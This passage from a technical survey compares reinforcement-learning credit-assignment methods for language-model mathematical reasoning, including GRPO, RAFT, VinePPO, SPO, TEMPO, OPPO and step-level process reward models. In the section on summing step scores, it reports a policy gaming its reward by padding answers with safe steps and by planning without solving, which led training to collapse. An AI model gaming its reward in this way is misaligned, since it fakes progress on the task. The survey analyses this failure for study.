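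A single small update on fresh samples follows a gradient that depends on how the trainer averages the kept answers. Let $N$ be the number of answers sampled for a question, $K$ the number that are right and $g_i$ the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability. Dividing the sum of the right answers' gradients by $N$ counts every kept answer equally, and the result averages to $\mathbb{E}[R\,g] = \nabla p$. This is the plain policy gradient with no baseline. Dividing by $K$ counts every solved question equally. In the limit of many samples, the result is

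$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid R = 1] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,g]}{p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p .$$

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives short proofs of both results. With a fixed $N$, questions without a successful answer contribute nothing to the gradient, and the weight on $\nabla p$ is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$ instead of $1/p$.

| Pass rate | Every kept answer equal | Every question equal, 8 samples | Every question equal, unlimited samples |
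|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.7 | 100 |

Counting questions equally favours hard ones much more strongly than GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. RAFT does this by keeping one answer per prompt. ReST-EM falls between counting questions equally and counting every right answer, because it keeps at most ten right answers per question. With 32 samples, a question with a pass rate of 0.9 yields about 29 right answers and one with a pass rate of 0.1 yields about three, so the cap reduces the ratio from nine to one to about three to one.

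Researchers disagree about which average is better. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for $\log p$, on the grounds that supervised learning maximizes the log-probability of the correct label and that $\nabla \log p$ combines the gradients of Pass@K for every K:

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k .$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Sampling more answers adds further terms, so extra samples change the objective as well as reducing noise. The paper reports that its method, MaxRL, needs up to 20 times fewer samples at test time than GRPO to reach the same results. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm. They point out that the analogy with supervised learning is exact only when a question has a single correct combination of reasoning and answer. If the model is flexible enough to answer every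 question correctly, every increasing function of $p$ has the same optimum, and the choice of function affects only the speed and order of learning. If the model must trade questions off against each other, different functions could lead to different solutions.

### Fresh and stale samples

Both gradient results require answers from the current policy. After the first update, the stored answers come from an older policy, and further training on them moves the model towards that older policy conditioned on success.

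Suppose training can change only the choice of method in the example, while slips stay as common as before. Training on the first collection of right answers, however long it continues, raises the probability of choosing A only to 3/4. Sampling again and refitting multiplies the odds of A by three each time, so the probability rises to 0.9 and then to 0.96. Following the gradient of the pass rate would keep raising it towards 1.

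Shao and colleagues tested the difference in the DeepSeekMath paper. They write the gradient of every training method in one form,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t c_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the answers and $c_t$ is what they call the gradient coefficient, the multiplier on each token. With one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect, the methods differ as follows.

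| Method | Source of answers | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples selected by people | 1 |
| Offline rejection fine-tuning | The model before this stage of training | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Online rejection fine-tuning | The current model | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| PPO | The current model | Advantage estimated with a critic |
| GRPO | Groups from the current model | Group advantage plus a drift term |

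The drift term is $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$. If the reference model chooses method A with probability 1/4 and the current model chooses it with probability 1/2, the term is −0.02 with DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04. That is one-fiftieth the size of a group advantage of ±1.

Shao and colleagues compared offline rejection fine-tuning, online rejection fine-tuning and GRPO on two benchmarks, starting from a supervised fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters. Online and offline rejection fine-tuning performed about equally at first, but the online version was clearly better later. The example predicts this pattern, because stored answers matter more as the model moves away from the policy that wrote them. GRPO did better still, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its coefficients, which vary in size and can be negative. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because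 a rule scored the answers for rejection fine-tuning while a trained reward model scored them for GRPO.

### RAFT against GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, removed that difference by scoring every answer with the same checking program. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on problems from a collection of about 860,000. Each round used 1,024 prompts, with four answers per prompt for RAFT and GRPO. Their version of RAFT keeps all the correct answers. RAFT++ adds PPO's importance ratio and clipping to correct for samples becoming stale between updates. Reinforce is the plain policy gradient with a reward of +1 or −1 and no baseline, and it uses the same ratio and clipping. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

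| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce without all-right and all-wrong groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++, which adds a correction for stale samples to RAFT, scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT on Qwen. GRPO, which also trains on wrong answers, beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed after a quick fall in its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. Raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28, as in DAPO, kept entropy higher and improved the later results on Llama.

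To find out why GRPO beat Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues then changed one part of Reinforce at a time on the Llama model. Leaving out prompts whose four answers were all wrong gave the largest gain. Leaving out prompts whose answers were all correct did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it leaves out the all-wrong prompts.

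Prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong still contribute to the Reinforce update. With rewards of ±1 and a pass rate of $p$, the expected update is $2\nabla p$, of which groups of $n$ answers that are all wrong contribute $(1-p)^{n-1}\nabla p$. With four answers per prompt and a pass rate of 0.1, that contribution is $0.73\nabla p$, so removing these groups discards over a third of the average signal on questions this hard. Removing them still improved training, so the noise they added must have outweighed their signal.

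One ablation does not fit the conclusion. Subtracting each prompt's average reward gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, which removes those groups just as effectively. If ignoring all-wrong prompts were the whole explanation, this variant should have helped, but Xiong and colleagues report that it did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. The remaining differences, such as the relative weights of right and wrong answers in mixed groups, may matter more than the paper suggests.

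*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* supports the narrower finding about prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. Its theory allows an update from the baseline term on these prompts, but skipping them worked better in practice.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones, which it learned to make less likely. They used the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight answers to each, and measured Pass@K. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

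| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

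The model that never trained on a right answer scored within a point of GRPO on single attempts and kept all of its original Pass@256 on MATH. The model trained only on right answers scored below the untrained model on MATH when given four or more attempts. The AIME figures are less reliable, because a single problem changes Pass@256 by 3.3 points.

Training only on right answers is the policy gradient with a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong answers is the policy gradient with a baseline of 1. A baseline does not change the expected gradient on fresh samples, so both methods follow $\nabla p$ on average, which makes the result less surprising. Weighting right answers by 0.1 and wrong ones by −1 is equivalent to using a baseline of 0.91 with a slightly higher learning rate. In the running example, training on only the right or only the wrong answers gives more than twice as much variance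 for the choice of A as using both with a baseline of 0.5.

Wrong answers thus change how much noise there is and which answers it affects, but they don't add a separate direction for learning. When a model solves a question 95% of the time, training on right answers alone pushes up 19 of every 20 samples, although hardly anything remains to learn from them, while training on wrong answers alone leaves those 19 untouched. On a question the model almost never solves, training on wrong answers alone pushes down nearly every sample. Subtracting the pass rate gives more weight to whichever kind of answer is rarer.

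This also helps reconcile the two papers. At a pass rate of 0.13, Llama's average accuracy before training, all four answers in a group are wrong 57% of the time. At 0.63, Qwen's starting accuracy on MATH, a group of eight is almost never all wrong. These figures are rough because pass rates vary a lot between questions, but Zhu and colleagues did study a model whose wrong answers were much more often informative.

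They recommend their weighted method for models that start out strong. Their second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode for reasoning at length, which they turned off for training. Training on wrong answers alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode on. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, so this run gives little evidence that penalties can teach a method the model does not know.

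### Diversity

Zhu and colleagues explain the loss at high K through the logits, the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. Suppose that after choosing A, the model can write the correct working in two ways, each with probability 3/8, or make a mistake with probability 1/4. Rewarding the first correct version raises its logit by 5/8, but it lowers the second correct version's logit by 3/8, which is more than the 1/4 by which it lowers the mistake's. Penalizing the mistake lowers its logit by 3/4 and raises each correct version's by 3/8.

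Over many samples, the two correct versions earn equal credit and become more likely together. With only a few samples, one gets ahead by luck, the model then samples it more often, and training only on correct answers keeps rewarding it. If a model is refit to match $n$ kept answers exactly, the probability that two of its answers differ is on average a fraction $1/n$ lower than after the ideal refit. With ten kept answers per question, three rounds would remove about 27% of this variety, even if every answer were equally good. Real models should lose less, because they generalise across questions and do not fit their samples exactly.

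Imitation does not always reduce diversity. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised Pass@K at every K they tested, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers on MATH from 44.0% to 48.8%. Dong and colleagues found that RAFT slightly increased the variety of words and phrases in the model's answers at a sampling temperature of 1, but most of their diversity measures fell at 0.7. ReST-EM ran for a few rounds, limited the number of answers per problem and restarted from the original model each time, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained continuously on the same 7,500 problems. The loss of diversity seems to depend on how long a model imitates its own successes, as well as on the absence of wrong answers from its training data.

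Training on successes may also harm a model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, describes this as a frequent effect of such training.

More recent methods tend to use wrong answers again, but with controlled weights. MaxRL subtracts the group's average reward and divides by that average, so each wrong answer in a group with at least one success gets −1. A right answer gets +1 if half the group is right and +7 if it is the only success in eight. *ANCORA* (2026) uses the same weights in a system that also learns to write its own questions. Like imitating only successes, this weighting emphasizes hard questions, but its penalties and rewards sum to zero within each group. Every token of an answer still gets the same weight.

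## Sampling continuations to value each step in VinePPO

Imitation and group comparison give every token of an answer the same weight, and PPO relies on a trained critic to weight tokens differently. VinePPO (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the value of a partial answer by having the current model finish it several times and counting how often the result is right. This is possible because a trainer can return to any point in an answer by feeding everything up to that point back to the model.

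### From continuations to credit

VinePPO changes only the part of PPO that computes advantages.

1. Sample an answer and split it into steps, such as lines of a derivation.
2. At the start of each step, feed the model the text up to that point and sample $K$ continuations.
3. Take the average reward of the continuations as the value of that state, $\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$.
4. Give every token in the step the change in value across it, $\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$.
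5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

A step's credit is the average reward of continuations that start after the step minus the average reward of continuations that start before it. Only the last step uses the answer's own reward, which replaces the first average. This is generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0$ and sampled values in place of the critic's predictions. The model doesn't train on the continuations themselves, because their steps have no value estimates.

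Unlike a critic's predictions, sampled values are correct on average, so setting $\lambda = 0$ adds no bias to the gradient for any $K$, even 1. The average return of the continuations sampled from before the step is a valid baseline because those continuations are independent of the step the model took.

In the three-step example, the value is 0.5 before the model chooses method A and 0.75 afterwards. With $K = 9$, the estimated advantage of A averages 0.25, with a standard error of

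$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{9} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{9}} \approx 0.22.$$

The uncertainty in a single estimate is thus nearly as large as the estimate itself. The estimate has the wrong sign about 8% of the time and is exactly zero about 10%.

| Credit for choosing A | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward minus 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.43 |
| VinePPO, $K$ = 1 | +0.25 | 0.66 |
| VinePPO, $K$ = 3 | +0.25 | 0.38 |
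| VinePPO, $K$ = 9 | +0.25 | 0.22 |

With one continuation per state, this credit is noisier than uniform credit. Sampling has a clearer advantage later in the answer. After a slip, every continuation fails, so the restatement in step 3 gets exactly zero credit for any $K$, while uniform credit gives it −0.5. Sampling should therefore help when a lot of text follows the decisive step, even if $K$ is small.

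### Results on two models

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH, after fine-tuning each model on the worked solutions in the relevant training set. They trained every method on 64 answers per question, eight in each of eight passes through the data. The baselines included DPO+, a variant of direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They tuned PPO extensively and used the same settings for VinePPO.

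| Method | RhoMath, GSM8K | RhoMath, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.3% | 15.5% | 69.6% | 32.8% |
| ReST-EM | 42.8% | 17.3% | 72.0% | 34.9% |
| RLOO | 44.5% | 17.3% | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 44.6% | 17.8% | 74.8% | 36.4% |
| DPO+ | 46.4% | 19.2% | 74.4% | 37.6% |
| PPO | 50.1% | 18.1% | 78.9% | 42.8% |
| VinePPO | 53.4% | 23.0% | 80.1% | 46.0% |

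The PPO and VinePPO runs differ only in where the values come from, so the difference in their results can be attributed to the values. Sampling more continuations also raised RhoMath's accuracy on MATH, from 19.9% with $K$ = 1 to 21.2% with $K$ = 3 and 23.0% with $K$ = 9. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO scored higher on test questions than the other methods, so its lead doesn't come only from fitting the training questions better.

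The budget of 64 answers doesn't count the continuations, which are most of what VinePPO generates. A typical MATH solution has about eight steps, so when $K$ is 9 each training answer needs about 72 continuations, which together contain roughly 40 times as much text as the answer. Training time is a fairer measure. An iteration of VinePPO took up to five times as long as one of PPO for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in 9 times fewer updates for the small model and 2.8 times fewer for the large one, so it reached that accuracy 3.0 and 1.51 times faster. It also needs no critic, which would have taken 112 gigabytes of memory for the larger model.

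### How accurate the critic was

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations at each step of DeepSeekMath's answers to MATH questions. They treated the average reward, which has a standard error of at most 0.03, as the step's true value, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of it. The accuracy of PPO's critic started low and rose to 65% over training, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time.

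Nine samples often miss this threshold when the true value is well away from 0 and 1. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible averages, 4/9 and 5/9, are both off by 0.056, which is too far. If it is 0.75, only seven successes out of nine come close enough, and that happens 30% of the time. VinePPO could score 70% to 90% only because most of the steps had values close to 0 or 1, where nine continuations nearly always agree. This makes the critic's failures more striking. It often rated hopeless partial answers as promising and nearly finished correct ones as poor. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer, while the errors from sampling shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic memorises openings, which resemble its training data, and can't generalise to the more varied text that follows.

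In a second test, the model wrote five possible next steps from a shared starting point, and each method had to identify the one with the highest true value. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The critic's accuracy stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly, while sampling was consistently much more accurate.

The same critic had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks, which would normally mean that it was well trained. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the critic's targets that its predictions account for:

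$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V_\psi)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

taking the final reward as the target. Much of this variation lies between questions. Suppose the model solves half of the questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and the critic knows only which kind it is looking at. The rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the critic's errors a variance of 0.0475, so the explained variance is 0.81. Yet this critic predicts the same value throughout an answer, so it gives no credit to any step before the last and can only guess which of five steps is best. A high explained variance is therefore compatible with having learned almost nothing about steps.

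In its ICML summary, *VinePPO* suggests that poor critics may explain why methods that ignore steps do so well. That doesn't fit well with its own results, where PPO beat GRPO by 6.4 points for DeepSeekMath on MATH. GRPO's group average already captures the difficulty of a question, so either PPO's critic contributed something more or PPO benefited from its more extensive tuning. The critic may, for instance, have recognised some answers that had already failed, even though it couldn't rank the next steps of an answer that could still succeed.

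### The cost of long answers

If steps stay the same size, the number of tokens VinePPO generates for continuations grows roughly with the square of an answer's length, because a longer answer has more steps and each continuation is longer. With steps of 100 tokens and $K$ = 9, a 500-token answer needs about 13,500 tokens of continuations, and a 10,000-token answer needs about 4.5 million. Kazemnejad and colleagues report a top speed of 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 processor. At that speed, valuing the steps of the 10,000-token answer would take about 15 minutes.

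All four comparisons in VinePPO used models of at most 7 billion parameters and fairly short solutions. Sampling beat a critic in that setting, but a larger critic with more training might generalise better, and for long answers it might be better to use the sampling compute on more questions.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, call VinePPO impractical for long reasoning and estimate values at fewer points. Their method, SPO, can end a segment partway through a line. For short answers, it ends a segment after every five tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, on the grounds that the value can hardly change where the model was nearly certain of the next token. It samples nine continuations at each boundary, and only the low-probability tokens receive the segment's credit.

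With RhoMath on GSM8K, SPO reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO and a published 53.4% for VinePPO. Ending segments after every two uncertain tokens worked slightly better than after every five, and much better than after every hundred. With DeepSeekMath, SPO roughly matched VinePPO while using far fewer segments.

However, much of that gain may not come from valuing steps. When Guo and colleagues kept GRPO's uniform credit but applied it only to the uncertain tokens, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6%, about the same as VinePPO. GRPO had been overfitting the training questions, and leaving out the near-certain tokens may have reduced the overfitting. But Fan's similar experiment on MATH, described earlier, produced a worse model than plain GRPO did.

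### Trees of answers

For long answers, SPO samples a tree. The model writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete answers. The value of a branch is the average value of the branches below it, and its credit is that value minus the average for the branches that share its parent. The branches used to estimate values also serve as training data. Sharing openings reduces the number of tokens the model has to generate. For answers of 2,000 tokens, the tree takes about 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate answers.

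Guo and colleagues tested the tree on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, training with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. These are its scores on 500 MATH problems under different length limits:

| Limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

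The large lead almost disappears when the token limit is long enough for the model to finish its answer. SPO seems mainly to have taught the model to reach the answer in fewer tokens, which is useful but different from solving harder problems. The credit is also coarse, because each answer has only three segments and the last one can be well over 2,000 tokens long under the longer limit.

An ordinary GRPO group already forms a tree wherever answers begin with the same words. TEMPO, the method that Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, propose, uses this tree without any extra sampling. The value of a prefix is the average reward of the answers that share it, much like the implicit process reward that Sullivan and Koller found in GRPO. TEMPO adds the change in this value to each token's usual credit:

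$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_{i,t} = \frac{\big(R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)\big) + \big(\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

In the four-answer example, the estimated value is 0.5 at the start, 2/3 after A and 0 after B. TEMPO gives the choice of A +1.33 in the two right answers and −0.67 in A-slip, whereas GRPO gives it +1 and −1. TEMPO gives the slip −2.33, but the restatement after it still receives −1. TEMPO therefore strengthens the signal at a branch but does not reduce the noise elsewhere.

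The correction is zero once an answer has diverged from all the others, because from then on the estimated value is that answer's own reward. The token where it diverges is therefore assigned the whole remaining change in value, including the effect of everything that comes later. Choosing B counts as a loss of 0.5, twice its true disadvantage, because the one sampled B answer went on to fail. With only six answers per question, many of the tokens where answers diverge will come early. Tran and colleagues list "let", "find" and "suppose" among the most common branching words in mathematics and interpret them as choices of strategy, though these words also often open a sentence.

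On MATH, TEMPO scored 87.0% with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 91.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.4% and 87.6% for GRPO. With the larger model, TEMPO reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on medical questions. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, with groups of three to nine answers, TEMPO's gains on MATH were only about 0.5 to 2 points, so the 4.6-point difference in the main results may be partly luck.

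More recent methods choose where to branch. After the slip in the example, further continuations are wasted because they all fail, while it is worth sampling many from the state before the choice of method. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) allocates a fixed amount of compute according to how often the policy reaches a prefix and how much the outcomes after it vary. But using earlier results to decide where to sample next can bias the value estimates. Suppose a trainer samples one continuation after method B, where the value is 0.25, and samples a second only if the first fails. The average reward it records will be 0.34 in expectation, because an early success ends the sampling. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) accepts a bias of this general kind in return for a better search and derives a bound on it. The bias is larger if a branch is assigned the value of its best continuation instead of the average.

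### Estimating value without sampling

OPPO, the method behind the credit budget in the first section, estimates how the value changes during an answer without any continuations. Its starting point is Bayes' rule. Write $\ell_t = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}$ for the log-odds of success. Each token then adds a term of its own:

$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + \log b_t, \qquad b_t = \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{right})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{wrong})}.$$

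In the example, A appears in 75% of right answers but only 25% of wrong ones, so $b$ is 3. The odds of success rise from 1 to 3 and the value from 0.5 to 0.75, as expected.

Neither probability is available in practice. Li and colleagues approximate the first by putting the correct answer in the prompt and measuring the probability the model gives each token it wrote. For the second, they use the probability the model gives the same token without the answer in the prompt. This takes one extra pass over the text, or two if a larger model does the scoring.

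The second replacement loses accuracy even if the first is perfect. The ordinary probability of A is 0.5, not 0.25, so the ratio is 1.5 and the estimated value rises only to 0.6. Choosing A gets +0.10 instead of +0.25. After the correct working, the estimate is still only 0.67, although the answer is then certain to be right. These errors occur even though the example assumes a perfect scoring model, which Li and colleagues claim would recover the exact recursion. They acknowledge that the approximation is worst near a value of 0.5, which is also where credit matters most.

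OPPO also discards the sign of its estimates. Before a final normalization across the group, it makes every token's credit positive in a right answer and negative in a wrong one, so only the size varies within an answer. The choice of A in A-slip is therefore still penalized. When Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without this rule, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%. The estimates had begun to reward tokens that merely resembled the correct answer. Accurate estimates shouldn't need the rule, since true advantages have mixed signs.

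Even so, the sizes seem informative. The full method beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks with both models tested. On MATH problems, the lead was 0.7 points for answers of up to 256 tokens and 10.8 points for those over 1,024, although each model's long answers may come from different problems. A 32-billion-parameter scorer improved the results further, but it also passes some of a stronger model's knowledge to the weaker one.

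### Whether re-feeding text restores the state

VinePPO assumes that a model reading a partial answer returns to the state it was in when it wrote that text. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) shows that this is not exactly true on standard software. A model stores intermediate results for each token as it writes. When it reads the same text back, it recomputes them in a different order, and rounding makes the results differ slightly.

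To measure the effect, Matteson took tokens where the model had almost picked another, swapped in that runner-up, and compared the success of continuations from the two versions. He ran three passes with the same random seeds. The first resumed from the stored state, the second repeated the first exactly, and the third re-fed the text. In the main test, on GSM8K with four continuations per version, the estimated credit had a different sign from the first pass's estimate in 15.1% of cases for the exact repeat and 33.8% for re-feeding. Across six setups, re-feeding raised this disagreement rate by 14 to 28 percentage points over the exact repeat. Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic removed every disagreement.

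These figures are a smaller problem for VinePPO than they may seem. Most of the changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit, and they showed no consistent direction. A tiny rounding difference can change one sampled word, after which the continuation diverges much as it would with a new random seed. VinePPO draws new random continuations anyway, so even with perfect replay, two independent estimates of A's advantage with $K$ = 9 would differ in sign about 32% of the time.

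Matteson therefore concludes that methods that average over many tokens are largely safe. The problem is greater for studies that use a few continuations to identify individual critical tokens. When Matteson selected tokens whose estimated credit had an absolute value of at least 0.5, the sets chosen with re-feeding and with exact resumption shared 34% to 90% of their combined members. Exact repeats shared 63% to 96%, so much of the instability comes from using so few continuations. Zhang adds that neither form of replay is enough for agents, because restoring the model's state doesn't undo changes that its actions made to files, web pages or other outside systems.

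## Rewarding individual steps in Math-Shepherd and PRIME

VinePPO samples new continuations for every step of every training answer and then throws them away. Sampling continuations once, in advance, and training a network to predict how they turn out takes less compute. The trainer can then use this network, called a process reward model, to score each step of a new answer with little more compute than processing the answer requires.

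### Labels from continuations

The first process reward models learned from human judgements. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset records whether individual steps of mathematical solutions are correct, but Shao and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in it at about 20%, even though trained annotators made them. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model, the completer, which finishes a solution $N$ times from the end of each step. If $a_j$ is the answer that continuation $j$ reaches and $a^*$ is the correct one, the step can receive either of two labels:

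$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \mathbf 1[a_j = a^*].$$

The scorer outputs a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for step $i$ and learns by minimising $-\sum_i [\,y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,]$.

The soft label estimates value in the same way as VinePPO, except that the completer, not the current policy, writes the continuations. The hard label only records whether success is still possible. Suppose the completer is as good as the model in the three-step example, and $N$ is 8, as in Math-Shepherd's training data. After method B, at least one continuation succeeds with probability $1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$, and after method A this is almost certain. A scorer that fits the hard labels perfectly would therefore give A about 1.00 and B about 0.90, although their values are 0.75 and 0.25.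 Math-Shepherd used hard labels for convenience and found that soft labels made little difference when it used the scorer only to choose among finished answers.

Math-Shepherd also compared its labels with human labels for 160 steps. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. More continuations reduced the agreement, because a completer with enough attempts sometimes reaches the right answer after a wrong step. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew.

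The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, giving a reward at the end of every step.

| Training | LLaMA2, GSM8K | LLaMA2, MATH | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO, learned score for the whole answer | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
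| PPO, learned score for each step | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step scores added 0.8 to 2.4 points. Both PPO runs used a learned scorer, so the table does not show whether step scores work better than a program that checks the final answer. The scorer also seems to have become outdated as the policy improved. Before reinforcement learning, the answer it picked from 256 Mistral samples on MATH was right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the majority vote was right 42.3% of the time and the scorer's pick 41.1%.

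### What a step score can mean

A score for a step may say that the step is correct, that the answer is promising after it, or that the step improved the odds. The A-slip answer separates these meanings:

| Meaning of the score | Choose A | Slip | Restate the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step is correct in itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of success after the step | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the chance of success | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

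The restatement copies the previous line, so it is correct, but it has no chance of leading to the right answer. If method B is sound, choosing it would score 1 for correctness, 0.25 for the chance of success and −0.25 for the change in that chance. Human annotators usually judge correctness, soft labels measure the chance of success, and the advantage is the change in that chance. Hard labels measure something between correctness and the chance of success.

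The difference matters little when the scorer only ranks finished answers. *Math-Shepherd* uses the lowest step score as the score of the whole answer, and the slip has the lowest score, or ties for it, on every row. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards, so the meaning of the score affects what the model learns to do.

### Adding up the scores

DeepSeekMath's step-scored variant of GRPO is a clear example of adding. Shao and colleagues take the scores of all the steps in a group of answers, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end:

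$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\,\mathrm{end}(j)\ge t}\frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf r)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf r)}.$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in answer $i$, $\mathrm{end}(j)$ is the position of that step's last token, and $\mathbf r$ contains every step score in the group. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to each step before a slip and 0 from the slip onward. Eight of the twelve steps in the four sampled answers score 1, which normalises to +0.71, and the other four normalise to −1.41. The steps of an A-right answer get +2.12, +1.41 and +0.71, and the steps of A-slip get −2.12, −2.83 and −1.41. The slip receives the largest penalty, whereas ordinary GRPO gives −1 to all three steps of A-slip.

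Shao and colleagues report that this variant beat outcome-only GRPO on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They plot the learning curves but do not state the margin.

A weakness of the sum is that a safe step, such as repeating what the question asks for, scores 1 and raises the advantage of every step before it. If A-slip had seven safe steps between the choice of method and the slip, the choice of A would have an advantage of +0.26 with the mean and standard deviation recomputed, even though the answer is still wrong. The model can thus gain by writing more safe steps and delaying the risky ones.

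Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed this in training. Their scorer, trained on PRM800K, gave high scores to steps that planned the solution and negative scores to wrong steps in executing it. When these scores were summed, the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Yet the scorer had the best average result reported at the time on ProcessBench, a standard test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge scorers by the policies they produce, and this case supports that view.

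### The minimum in place of the sum

PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, replaces the sum of future scores with their minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score among the $n$ steps of an answer, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

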